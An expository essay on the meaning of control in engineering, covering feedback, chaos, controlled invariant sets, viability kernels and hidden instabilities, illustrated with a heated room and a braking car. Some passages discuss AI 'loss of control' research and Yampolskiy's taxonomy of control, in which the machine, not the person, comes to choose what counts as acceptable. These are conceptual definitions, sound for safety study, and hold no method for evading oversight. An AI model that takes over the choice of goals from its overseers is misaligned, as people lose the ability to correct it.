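# Control as staying within limits, and the claim that control of complex systems is an illusion

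## Systems, phase space and feedback

In engineering, to control a system is to act on it so that it behaves in a desired way. By one common, more exact definition, a system is under control when its outputs stay within a set of values that someone has declared acceptable. A thermostat that keeps a room between, say, 19 and 21 °C therefore controls the room's temperature, even though it does not fix the temperature at any particular minute and nobody in the house knows without looking whether it is 19.4 or 20.7. Critics, many of whom draw on chaos theory or systems thinking, reply that the room is a poor guide to complex systems, whose interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody can infer from the parts individually. They argue that people can at best steer an economy or an ecosystem, and that full control of one is an illusion.

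Both sides take their vocabulary from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose behaviour changes over time. The example of a heated room is enough to introduce most of these terms.

### The heated room

Suppose that every minute the room loses 0.5% of the temperature difference between itself and the outdoors, and that its heater, when on, adds 0.2 °C a minute. Write T for the room's temperature and D for the temperature outdoors, and let u be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Then the room's temperature changes at the rate

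dT/dt = 0.005 (D − T) + 0.2 u

in degrees per minute. If it is 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the room cools by 0.1 °C a minute with the heater off and warms by 0.1 °C a minute with it on.

The switch u is the *input*, which the controller can change. The outdoor temperature D is a *disturbance*, an influence the controller does not choose. An open window would be another. The *output* is whatever someone observes or cares about, here the room's temperature. A textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, divides up a heated house in the same way, with room temperature as the output and escaping heat as the disturbance.

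The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines how the system develops. The idea comes from astronomy. Åström and Murray explain in *Feedback Systems* (2006) that anyone who knows the present positions and velocities of all the planets can predict their motion without knowing their earlier positions. *State-Variable Concepts*, a section of another control textbook, adds the condition that the list be the smallest one sufficient for prediction.

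For the room as described so far, the list has one entry, T. Now swap the heater for a heavy iron radiator. Two rooms may both stand at 20 °C, one with a hot radiator and one with a cold radiator, and within minutes their temperatures will differ. The radiator's temperature therefore belongs to the state, even though the thermostat on the wall does not measure it. Outputs usually contain less than the whole state in just this way. Control theory writes the general case as a pair of equations,

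dx/dt = f(x, u), y = h(x, u),

where x is the state, u the input and y the measured output. The first equation gives the motion and the second gives what the instruments show of it.

A system's *phase space*, or state space, is the space of all its possible states, and each state is a point in it. The phase space of the room with the radiator is a plane, with air temperature along one axis and radiator temperature along the other. As the evening goes on, the point that represents the room traces a *path* on this plane. The Sun and its eight planets need six numbers each (three for position, three for velocity), so their phase space has 54 dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but the system's present state is still a point in it and its history is still a path.

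Åström and Murray use the word *feedback* for two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. The room's temperature affects the thermostat, which controls the heater, which changes the room's temperature. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they call it open if any of these connections is cut.

The difference shows when the weather changes. Suppose an open-loop timer runs the heater for half of every hour. With 0 °C outdoors, the room settles at around 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to −10 °C, the room cools to around 10 °C, because the timer doesn't respond to temperature. A thermostat instead turns the heater on when the room falls to 19 °C and off when it rises to 21 °C. At 0 °C outdoors, the room alternates between about twenty minutes of warming and twenty minutes of cooling. At −10 °C, the heater runs for about three quarters of the time and the room still stays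 between 19 and 21 °C, without anyone having to forecast the cold. This works only within the heater's capacity, since it can keep the room at most 40 °C warmer than the outdoors. At −25 °C outdoors, the heater stays on the whole time and the room cools towards 15 °C.

Feedback can also do harm. A radiator stays hot after its valve shuts, so if a thermostat shuts the valve only when the room reaches 21 °C, the room will get hotter than that. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat therefore turns the heater off a little early. If the delay is long and the correction strong, the corrections can drive the system into growing swings. Åström and Murray also note that feedback makes a system less sensitive to variations in its own parts but lets noise from the sensors into the system.

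### A ball in two valleys

A ball rolls, with some friction, over two valleys separated by a ridge. Its state is its position and velocity. Wherever it starts, it will almost always come to rest at the bottom of one of the valleys.

Each valley floor is an *attractor*, a set of states that nearby paths approach. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Whether a ball starts in the left valley's basin depends on its velocity as well as its position. A ball left of the ridge that is moving right fast enough will cross the ridge and settle on the other side, so its starting state belongs to the right valley's basin. The boundary between the basins therefore runs through phase space and need not match any line on the ground.

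A ball at rest exactly on the ridge top would stay there, but the slightest touch would send it down one side or the other. The ridge top is therefore a point of balance without being an attractor. A push has a lasting effect only if it moves the ball into a different basin, so a light push near the boundary can matter more than a hard one that leaves the ball in the same basin.

An attractor need not be a single point. The thermostat's room has one too, though the room never comes to rest. A room that starts at 5 °C warms up and joins the forty-minute cycle between 19 and 21 °C, and a room that starts at 30 °C cools down and joins the same cycle. The attractor here is a loop. (The state has to include whether the heater is on, since at 20 °C the room may be going either way.)

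Feedback created that loop. Without the thermostat, and with the heater off, the room would cool to the outdoor temperature. Much of control engineering consists of supplying an attractor where the uncontrolled system has none or has one in the wrong place. The Wright brothers' early aeroplane was unstable by itself, like the ball on the ridge, and Åström and Murray note that the pilot had to correct its flight continuously.

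### Chaos in one line of arithmetic

In the systems described so far, nearby starting points have similar futures unless they are close to the boundary of a basin. In some other systems, nearby starting points can have very different futures wherever they are. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Ecologists use rules of this family as crude models of a population that grows until crowding reduces it. The rule contains no randomness, and its output never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, because 4x(1 − x) is largest at x = ½, where it equals 1.

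Here are two runs, one from 0.3 and the other from 0.3001.

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30000 | 0.30010 | 0.00010 |
| 2 | 0.53760 | 0.53716 | 0.00044 |
| 4 | 0.02249 | 0.02198 | 0.00051 |
| 6 | 0.32084 | 0.31434 | 0.00650 |
| 8 | 0.44762 | 0.47546 | 0.02784 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.00961 | 0.03381 |
| 12 | 0.55416 | 0.14650 | 0.40766 |

For the first few steps, one run is a good forecast of the other. By step 12 it is useless as a forecast, although the values in both runs are still between 0 and 1.

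This is *chaos*, deterministic behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially while the paths stay bounded. Two savings accounts with the same interest rate, opened with slightly different sums, also grow apart exponentially, but they aren't chaotic because both balances grow without limit. In a chaotic system the paths are bounded, so they repeatedly separate and fold back.

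The *Lyapunov exponent* measures the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate. In the table, the gap grows by a factor of about 4,077 in twelve steps, or about a doubling per step on average. Doubling corresponds to an exponent of ln 2, about 0.693, which is this rule's exact long-run exponent for almost every starting value. The close match after only twelve steps is luck. The exponent can be calculated directly by taking the natural logarithm of the size of the rule's slope, |4 − 8x|, at each point and averaging over a very long run. The averaging is needed because the stretching is uneven. Near x = ½ the slope is almost zero and neighbouring points briefly draw together, as they do between steps 8 and 9, when the gap shrinks from 0.028 to 0.009. The exponential growth describes only small gaps, since two numbers between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart.

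A positive exponent indicates chaos. The room has a negative exponent when the heater follows a fixed timetable. If two copies of the room run on the same timetable and one starts a degree warmer, the gap between them shrinks by half a percent a minute, to about a twentieth of a degree after ten hours.

### One word, three questions

"Control" can mean at least three different things here, and a system can pass on one of them and fail on another.

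A controller can keep the room inside a chosen set, the band from 19 to 21 °C, unless the weather turns too cold for the heater. In mathematics, a set in which a controller can keep a system indefinitely is called a controlled invariant set.

Engineers call a system controllable if someone can bring it from any state to any other. The room is not controllable in this sense, because it has a heater and no cooler, and no setting of the switch will take it below the outdoor temperature or more than 40 °C above it. Being able to reach a state does not mean being able to stay there. A gunner can choose a charge and an angle so that a shell passes through almost any point within range, but cannot make it stop there.

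If people open the door at odd times, nobody can say whether the room will be at 19.4 or 20.7 °C at three o'clock tomorrow, because each draught shifts the timing of the cycle, but "between 19 and 21" is still a good forecast. The chaotic rule also has an unpredictable path within a predictable range, though for a different reason. Measuring its starting value ten times more finely extends the forecast by only three or four steps, yet the path always stays between 0 and 1 without any controller.

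Everyday usage often doesn't separate prediction from control. MIT News, reporting on how much information control requires, writes that a chaotic system without a minimum of information would "continue to spiral out of control". It also says that controlling a rabbit population requires information that lets a manager predict next year's numbers. That may be true of rabbits, but the example of the draughty room shows that it isn't true of every system.

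Different groups tend to ask different questions, and control engineers work on the first two. Åström and Murray note that the meaning of "control" varies between communities, and define it for their own purposes as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Engineers want a closed loop to be stable, meaning that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, which is close to asking whether the system stays inside a set. They also ask which states the system can reach with a suitable input. They use prediction mostly as a tool, in the model from which the controller computes its corrections.

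Systems thinkers start from cases where there is no model of the system, or where the system reacts to attempts to control it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already considering such cases in the 1940s, when he founded cybernetics, the study of communication and feedback in animals and machines. An essay on his legacy, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), contrasts older technologies, whose behaviour engineers could specify and predict fairly exactly, with the newer feedback machines that worried him. Later writers in this tradition apply the second and third questions to governments, markets and public debate. They doubt that anyone outside such a system can bring it to a chosen state or predict what an intervention will do.

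AI researchers ask all three questions, often without saying which. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses of the word "control" and finds that much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI never defines it. When the loss is described, it is usually as an AI system that people can no longer constrain, which is a question about staying within limits. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. This definition puts the limits on the world instead of the machine. A thermostat's band is a small example of such a set, and a reliable food supply is a much larger one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks instead how far a machine could surpass people at tasks that depend on predicting the results of one's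 choices, given that chaos makes some forecasts impossible for any mind.

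## Control as keeping a system within limits

The *bounded-set definition* of control, keeping outputs within an allowed set, fits living bodies as well as it fits thermostats. A person's temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar vary all day without harm, but a large enough change in any of them is fatal. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, called such quantities *essential variables*. An animal survives only while its essential variables stay within limits, which differ between species.

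Most measurable variables in an animal are not essential in this sense. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, while a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. Ashby thought experimenters could tell the two kinds of variable apart, at least roughly, because an animal recovers from a large change in an inessential variable, whereas after a large change in an essential one the deviations grow until the animal has become very different from what it was.

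The body keeps blood glucose within a range, which Ashby put at about 0.06 to 0.18 per cent, rather than at one value. If the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. This response begins a little before the lower limit, so it has some time to work. If the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys excrete glucose as well.

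In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby restated survival in terms of sets. A mouse trying to escape from a cat may have its head turned either way, and may have one ear or two, and still count as alive, but not if it is in four pieces. The states that people agree to call a living mouse form a set, and the mouse survives an encounter with the cat if it starts and ends in this set. Ashby described a water-bath kept between 36 and 37 °C, an automatic pilot and a cyclist in the same way. For the automatic pilot, the acceptable set is all positions in which yaw, pitch and roll are within limits, and the disturbances include gusts of wind and passengers moving about the cabin.

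Variables other than the essential ones are free to change, and some may have to change a great deal. Ashby's example is a fencer without armour, who survives a duel by watching his opponent and parrying. If he succeeds, his blood volume stays within normal limits, much as if there had been no duel. A tortoise gets a similar result from its shell without doing anything.

### The formal definition

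In the 1970s the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop *viability theory*, a general mathematics of systems that must stay within constraints. Control engineers arrived at much the same mathematics while working on machines whose valves open only so far and whose parts break above a certain load. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999), a survey of the engineering literature, cites 178 works.

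To state the definition, add the disturbances w to the equation of motion, which becomes dx/dt = f(x, u, w). Let U be the inputs that the controller may use and W the disturbances that may occur. A set S of states is *controlled invariant* if, for every starting state in S, the controller can choose inputs from U that keep the path in S at all later times, whatever disturbances from W occur. (Engineers often add the word "robust" when the definition covers disturbances.)

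A set is *positively invariant* if paths that start in it never leave, with no choice of input needed. The interval from 0 to 1 is positively invariant under the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x). In winter, a room's comfortable temperature range is only controlled invariant, because the temperature leaves that range unless the heater runs. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), a paper on the safety of robots that learn from demonstrations, gives both definitions.

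The definition has to cover every state in S. If the controller could not prevent an exit from one of them, a disturbance might push the system into that state, and the guarantee would fail for the others too. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states that a controller can guarantee that a system meets its constraints for all time, under bounded disturbances, if and only if the state lies in a robust controlled invariant set. The guarantee requires such a set because the states from which some way of choosing inputs gives the guarantee themselves form one. If the controller chooses inputs that way, every state the system passes through also has the guarantee, so the system never leaves the set.

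### The test at the boundary

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem that lets us check the definition for continuously moving systems without following every path for ever. A continuous path can leave a closed set only through its boundary, so we need to check the system's velocity only there. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains geometrically that the set is positively invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point is directed into the set or along its edge. The permitted directions at a point x form the *tangent cone*, written T(x). The theorem assumes that only one path leads on from each state. Otherwise one path from a boundary point might stay in the set while another left it.

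With a controller, the test becomes a search for one good input at each boundary point. With disturbances as well, that input has to work against all of them, a case that *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) treats for the orientation of a rotating body. In symbols, for every x on the boundary there must be a u in U such that

f(x, u, w) belongs to T(x) for every w in W.

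A room makes this concrete. Take one with better insulation than the room described earlier, and a heater with a dial instead of a switch. With T and D as before, h for the heating and time in hours, the room's temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − D) + h, with h anywhere from 0 to 2.5 degrees an hour.

The room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour. Suppose the allowed set is 18 to 22 °C, so its boundary consists of two points, 18 °C and 22 °C.

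When the room is at 18 °C, its temperature must not fall. The most the controller can do is turn the heater fully on. The room then stays at 18 °C or warms if −0.1 (18 − D) + 2.5 ≥ 0, which means D is at least −7.

At 22 °C the temperature must not rise. The most the controller can do to prevent a rise is turn the heater off. The temperature then stays constant or falls if −0.1 (22 − D) ≤ 0, which means D is at most 22.

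So the heater can keep the room within the band, whatever temperature in the band it starts from, if and only if the outdoor temperature stays between −7 and 22 °C. At −8 °C outdoors, a room at 18 °C cools by 0.1 degrees an hour even with the heater fully on. At 23 °C outdoors, a room at 22 °C warms up even with the heater off.

Many control rules can keep the room between 18 and 22 °C. One sets the heating at 2.5 degrees an hour when the room is at 18 °C and reduces it linearly to zero at 22 °C. With a steady outdoor temperature, the room settles at about 19.0 °C if it is 0 °C outside and about 20.3 °C if it is 10 °C outside. The rule uses only the room's temperature, and it works however the outdoor temperature varies between −7 and 22 °C.

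The boundary test fails for systems that move in jumps, because a jump can pass over the boundary. For example, if the chaotic rule becomes 5x(1 − x), both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 still go to 0, which is inside the interval, but the midpoint goes to 1.25, which is outside. For such systems, one has to check every point of the set.

### Finding the safe set

In mild enough weather, every state in the room's allowed set passes the test. Often only some of the states in an allowed set do. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and the allowed set contains every state in which it has not hit the wall. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is in the allowed set, but it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the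 driver does.

The safe set is what remains after the removal of all such doomed states. One can find it in rounds:

1. Remove every state from which the car hits the wall within one second even with the brakes fully on. At 20 metres per second it travels 16 metres in the first second of braking, so all distances under 16 metres go.
2. Remove every state from which the best braking leads, one second later, to a state that is already gone. At 20 metres per second this takes out all distances under 24 metres.
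3. Do the same again, and the limit moves to 25 metres.

A fourth round removes nothing more at this speed. In general, a car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, and the safe set contains the states with at least that much room. This set passes the boundary test because if a car is exactly v²/16 metres from the wall and the driver brakes fully, its state moves along the edge of the set until the car stops at the wall.

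Viability theorists call the result of this trimming the *viability kernel*. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the idea to ecosystem management, describes it as the set of starting states from which some controls can keep the system acceptable forever. It is also the largest controlled invariant set inside the allowed set. A state belongs to the kernel if at least one of its possible futures stays within the constraints. This condition is too weak when chance selects the future, so Aubin defined an invariance kernel for such cases, which requires every possible future to stay within the constraints. The safe set of a system with both a controller and disturbances combines the two requirements, because some choice of inputs must keep the system within the constraints under every permitted disturbance.

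*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes the trimming as a computer procedure. The procedure starts with a list of state–action pairs that avoid immediate failure. It deletes the pairs that lead out of the current set of states, then deletes the states with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Trimming a continuous space exactly would require operations on sets of any shape, which no computer can carry out. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore replaces the continuous space with a grid. A bounded set contains only finitely many grid points, so the trimming must eventually stop.

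In the standard grid algorithm, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, the computed set approaches the true kernel from outside. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), it generally includes some points that are not in the kernel, and their share shrinks as the grid gets finer. A system that relied on a coarse grid could therefore treat a state as safe even though no control could keep the system within its limits from there. An alternative is to start from a small set already proved controlled invariant and enlarge it. This misses some safe states, but it never includes an unsafe one if each enlargement is proved. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) removes states from a larger set but still ends with a set that is controlled invariant. Its method returns an empty set only if no controlled invariant set exists with a chosen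 margin of robustness.

An empty safe set need not mean immediate failure. Suppose the temperature outside the room drops to −10 °C and stays there. With the heater fully on, the room drifts towards 15 °C, so no starting temperature in the band is safe for ever. Some starting temperatures are good enough for one cold night:

| Hours at −10 °C | Starting temperatures from which the room stays in the band |
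| --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.7 to 22 °C |
| 4 | 19.5 to 22 °C |
| 6 | 20.5 to 22 °C |
| 8 | 21.7 to 22 °C |
| 10 | none |

Each row is a *finite-horizon viability kernel*, the set of states from which some input keeps the system within its constraints up to a given time, as defined in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013). The longest possible stay here is about eight and a half hours, starting from 22 °C. A general theorem in *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* states that if a closed and bounded set has an empty kernel, there is a finite upper limit on how long any path can stay in it. The paper calls this limit the longest "life expectation" in the set.

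### Control relative to what?

As the room example shows, whether a system is under control can be answered only after specifying the allowed set, the range of disturbances, the available inputs and the length of time. The table below changes one feature of the room at a time and gives the outdoor temperatures at which the controller can still keep the room within the band indefinitely.

| Room | Outdoor temperatures |
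| --- | --- |
| As described | −7 to 22 °C |
| Narrower band, 20 to 21 °C | −5 to 21 °C |
| Stronger heater, up to 3.5 degrees an hour | −17 to 22 °C |
| Added cooler, up to 1 degree an hour | −7 to 32 °C |
| Open window that triples the heat loss | 9.7 to 22 °C |

When it is −10 °C outdoors, the room as described is under control over a six-hour night if someone warms it to 21 °C beforehand, but not over a winter. With the stronger heater, it is under control over the winter too.

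Whether a larger system can be controlled also depends on the limits and the shocks. A central bank might be able to keep inflation between 0 and 10 per cent through a year of ordinary shocks but not between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent through a war. People who disagree about whether the economy is controllable may have different bands or shocks in mind, and may still agree about how economies work. A defender of the bounded-set definition can fairly ask a critic which set, disturbances, inputs and time span the claim of impossibility covers, and the critic can ask the same of anyone who claims to have a system under control.

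### Limits without forecasts

The definition is attractive mainly because it doesn't require exact prediction. Like the thermostat, this room's controller needs only a guarantee that the outdoor temperature will stay between −7 and 22, rather than a weather forecast.

This is possible because the band has width. If the room had to stay at exactly 20 °C, the heating would have to equal 0.1 (20 − D) at every moment. The controller would have to measure the outdoor temperature D exactly and respond to it instantly, and any error would break the requirement. With a band of any positive width, the controller can let the room temperature drift a little and then correct it.

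Control can also work when the system itself is only partly known. Suppose the insulation is uncertain, and the room could lose anywhere from 8 to 12 per cent of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference every hour. In the worst case, the heater can hold 18 °C only down to −2.8 °C outdoors instead of −7 °C. The uncertainty narrows the range of outdoor temperatures the heater can handle by about four degrees, but the guarantee within the remaining range is as firm as before. Chaotic systems are a harder case of the same kind, and researchers have kept some of them inside a chosen set without being able to predict their paths for long.

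The controller needs bounds on the disturbances it will face. Somebody has to know that the outdoor temperature will not go below −7 °C and that nobody will leave a window open. It is much easier to know a disturbance's bounds than how it will vary over time. A century of weather records supports the claim that a town's winters stay above some temperature, but doesn't help forecast the temperature on a particular day in January. A bound is still a claim about the future, and every guarantee that a system will stay within limits depends on one.

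The second attraction is that engineers already write their requirements as limits. A specification for a bridge or a chemical reactor gives maximum loads and temperatures rather than their values at each moment. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, observe that sets arise naturally in constraints, uncertainties and design specifications. For example, a motor has a maximum force, a disturbance has a maximum size, and a customer has a maximum acceptable error. With all three expressed as sets, an engineer can check in one calculation whether the motor is strong enough to meet the customer's requirement. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, use the same approach to compute an aircraft's safe flight envelope, plan paths for an underwater vehicle and study the management of renewable resources.

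The definition also lets a buyer compare controllers without opening them up. Ashby imagined choosing between two water-baths by exposing each to similar disturbances for a day and then looking at the temperature records. He would buy the one whose record didn't show when anyone had added cold water. This test is weaker than a proof, because a day's record covers only that day's disturbances. The car shows another weakness, since its record is still perfect 20 metres from the wall.

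Proving that a system can be kept within limits has required a lot of computation. Blanchini and Miani trace many of the methods to work on dynamic games in the early 1970s, and report that engineers later abandoned them because the computers of the time were too weak. Engineers have returned to them now that computers are faster, but a grid with 100 points along each axis has ten thousand points for a system with two state variables and a trillion for one with six. Engineers therefore often use simpler tests, which Blanchini and Miani call *conservative*. A system that passes a conservative test has the property in question, but a system that fails may have it too. So if a simple method finds no safe set for a complex system, that is not evidence that the system has none.

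### A definition shared with the sceptics

Writers who doubt that people can control advanced AI have used a similar definition. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people who deal with them, cannot do. They define control as system A's ability to influence system B so as to achieve "A's desired subset of state space". A state here is a condition of the universe, so the limits apply to the whole world, not only to the machine.

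They add that people who want control usually aim at output controllability, the ability to control what comes out of a system, rather than state controllability, the ability to control its inner state. A passenger who wants an aircraft to stay level cares about its angle, not the pressure in each hydraulic line. In textbooks, however, output controllability usually means the ability to bring the output to any value. The bounded-set definition requires less, so a room with a heater and no cooler can satisfy it.

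In another respect, Brcic and Yampolskiy's wording is too weak, because a system can achieve a subset of states without staying in it, as with the gunner's shell. They use other terms for staying. *Robustness* is the property of remaining within the desired subset despite perturbations. *Safety* is the property of not leaving it, which they judge by the worst case, as though against an ideal adversary. A *catastrophic outcome* is any state from which return to the subset is impossible. The strong form of the bounded-set definition, with a controlled invariant set and a stated range of disturbances, combines their control with their robustness. They have no term for the state of the car at 20 metres, which is still within the limits but certain to leave them. Such a state can be described as lying outside the viability kernel.

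The survey also warns that this kind of control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. The definition does not specify which set to choose, so if a heater's owner sets it to 45 °C, an invariant-set proof can still certify that it holds the room at that temperature.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list four kinds of control, taken from Yampolskiy's earlier work. Under explicit control, the machine carries out a request literally, as the heater does. Under implicit control, it first adjusts the request using common sense. Under aligned control, it tries to work out what the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run. From the first kind to the last, the choice of the allowed set shifts from the person to the machine.

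## Where the definition falls short, and its rivals

### A stone in a hollow

A stone at the bottom of a hollow meets the bounded-set definition, though nobody is controlling it. If wind or an animal pushes it too weakly to send it over the rim, it rolls back, so its position stays within a set under a stated range of disturbances. The formal version doesn't exclude the stone either. It requires only that some choice of inputs keeps the path in the set, and if the path stays there whatever anyone does, every choice qualifies.

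The stone lacks a controller. A control system in the engineer's sense has five parts: a variable to control, a way to sense it, a reference value or range, a range of actions that affect it, and a rule for choosing the action that brings the sensed value closer to the reference. A thermostat has all five. A householder can change the temperature of a room by turning a dial, but would have to dig a different hollow to change where the stone rests. This difference remains even if we count gravity and the slope of the hollow, which push the stone back, as its sensor and rule.

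Causing an outcome is also not enough for control. Frost splits rock without controlling it. But quarry workers control slate when they leave it out wet on winter nights for frost to split into thin sheets, because they vary what they do until they have the sheets they want.

Another repair keeps the mathematics and adds the condition that the output would leave the set if nobody acted. The well-insulated room with the dial heater meets this condition, because with the heater off it drifts to the outdoor temperature and leaves the band from 18 to 22 °C. But the condition does not require a sensor. At a fixed heating of h degrees an hour, the room settles 10h degrees above the outdoor temperature. If the weather stays between 0 and 4 °C, the owner can fix the dial at 1.8 degrees an hour and the room will stay within the band without a thermometer. The room needs feedback only when the outdoor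 temperature varies by more than the width of the band. Whether the owner with the fixed dial "controls" the room is partly a matter of words. If she only wants a warm room, she may prefer the fixed dial, which has no sensor to break. Staying within limits is different from being under control, and sometimes safety depends on staying within limits.

### Sets that are too wide

If the set of acceptable states is wide enough, anyone can declare any system controlled. If the outdoor temperature stays between −7 and 22 °C, an unheated room that starts in that range stays in it too. By this definition, an owner who accepts any temperature in that range has the unheated room under control.

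A defender of the definition can answer that most of the information in a claim of control is in the width of the set, which the definition requires people to state. For the room, the boundary test gives the narrowest band that the heater can guarantee in all weather from −7 to 22 °C. That band is 18 to 22 °C, because full heating can warm the room to only 18 °C on the coldest day, and the room can reach 22 °C on the hottest day with the heater off. The heater reduces the range of possible temperatures from 29 degrees to 4, which is a fair measure of how much control it gives.

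The same comparison works for less tidy systems. A central bank that claims to control inflation should be able to say how far inflation would range without its interventions, though that figure is much harder to obtain for an economy. The calculation doesn't determine how narrow the band must be, which depends on the people in the room.

### Sets that leave something out

A gas boiler can keep a room at a steady 20 °C while the room slowly fills with carbon monoxide. Similarly, a hospital might keep every recorded waiting time under four hours by making ambulances queue outside, where waiting time isn't recorded.

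Somebody has to think of carbon monoxide before it can be added to the list of limits, and as with the heater set to 45 °C, no proof can show that the list is the right one. This is less of a problem for Ashby's essential variables, because an animal's death shows that a variable mattered. In a hospital or an economy, the evidence that a limit is missing often comes late, and people disagree about it.

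Omitting a limit can also make a system look more controllable than it is. Suppose the household can clear the gas only by keeping a window open, which triples the heat loss. The heater can then keep the temperature within limits only if it is at least 9.7 °C outdoors. At 5 °C, the household can keep either the temperature or the gas within limits, but not both. Each new limit removes states from the allowed set, so it can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. A proof of control may therefore hold for a list that omits an important limit but fail for the full list.

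### A hidden state that grows

The output of a system can also look fine while the rest of its state runs away. Take a system with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₂, with output y = x₁.

The input u acts only on x₁, and the output shows only x₁. With the input at zero, x₁ shrinks towards zero and x₂ grows at a rate proportional to its size. Here are both variables in that case, with x₂ starting at one thousandth.

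| Time | Output x₁ | Hidden variable x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.403 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22.0 |

In ten units of time, x₂ grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A controller that pushes harder on x₁ would bring the output to zero faster but would not affect x₂.

More testing of the same kind would not help. The engineer Rudolf Kalman proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) that the state of any linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect a part and whether the outputs reveal it. (A system is linear if its rates of change are weighted sums of its states and inputs.) He also proved that the relation between inputs and outputs identifies only the part that the inputs affect and the outputs reveal. An experimenter who tried every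 possible input on the system above, starting from rest and with perfect instruments, would conclude that it consists of x₁ alone, and that model would predict the output exactly.

Even if x₂ affects nothing anyone cares about in the model, its growth rarely stays harmless in a physical machine, because the equations are only approximations. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, called such cases "hidden instabilities". He warned that once a hidden variable becomes large, interactions neglected by the linear model may become important, or the system may suffer physical damage. Kalman's example is an analogue computer, a machine that imitates another system with electrical signals. Noise disturbs an unstable hidden part, and the instability magnifies the disturbance. The output shows nothing wrong until the signals exceed the range in which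 the computer behaves linearly, and then the computer stops working.

Ordinary algebra can hide an instability from engineers. They often describe a system by its *transfer function*, a formula that relates output to input. In one of Kalman's examples, a system with three state variables has a transfer function with the factor s − 2 in both the numerator and the denominator. Cancelling it leaves the formula of a stable system with two variables, but the real system still has a hidden part that grows more than sevenfold in each unit of time. Kalman complained that design methods based on such cancellations only hide the unwanted behaviour. Sampling in digital control can also hide behaviour. If a room's temperature rises and falls once a day and the controller reads the thermometer only at noon each day, the readings will be constant.

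These examples need different fixes. In Kalman's three-variable system, the input affects the hidden part, so an extra sensor would let a controller stabilise it. In the system in the table, an extra sensor would only let people watch x₂ grow, and stabilising it would require adding an input that acts on x₂.

The bounded-set definition can handle the objection by placing limits on the state as well as the output. Suppose x₂ must stay between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.001, it passes 1 after about 6.9 units of time, whatever the controller does. The only safe starting value is exactly zero, and if any disturbance can reach x₂, the safe set is empty. The definition then correctly classifies this system as not under control. Limits on the output are enough when every hidden part decays to zero on its own, as x₂ would if its equation were dx₂/dt = −x₂. Engineers call such systems *detectable*.

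But someone has to know that x₂ exists before anyone can set a limit on it. By Kalman's result, they can't learn this from tests of inputs and outputs, so they have to open the machine or know how it was built. This is the most serious of the four objections, because the others concern the choice of set and this one can remain after people have agreed on everything they want.

### Controllability in the classical sense

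*Classical controllability*, the engineers' older notion, is the ability to bring a system from any state to any other. It doesn't include an allowed set. Kalman's version, which Gilbert quotes, adds that the transfer must take a finite time.

For linear systems there is a quick test. Write the system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x is the list of n state variables, the matrix A describes how they affect each other, and B describes how the inputs affect them. Put the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side to form one matrix. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. With two state variables and one input there are only two columns, B and AB, and the system passes unless one is a multiple of the other.

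Take a trolley on a straight track, with position p and velocity v, and let the input u be its acceleration. Then dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and with the state written as (p, v),

B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0).

B is the direction in which the input directly changes the state, here by changing the velocity. AB is the direction in which that change then moves the state, since a change in velocity changes the position. The two directions are independent, so the rank is 2, and someone who can push the trolley both ways can bring it to any combination of position and velocity.

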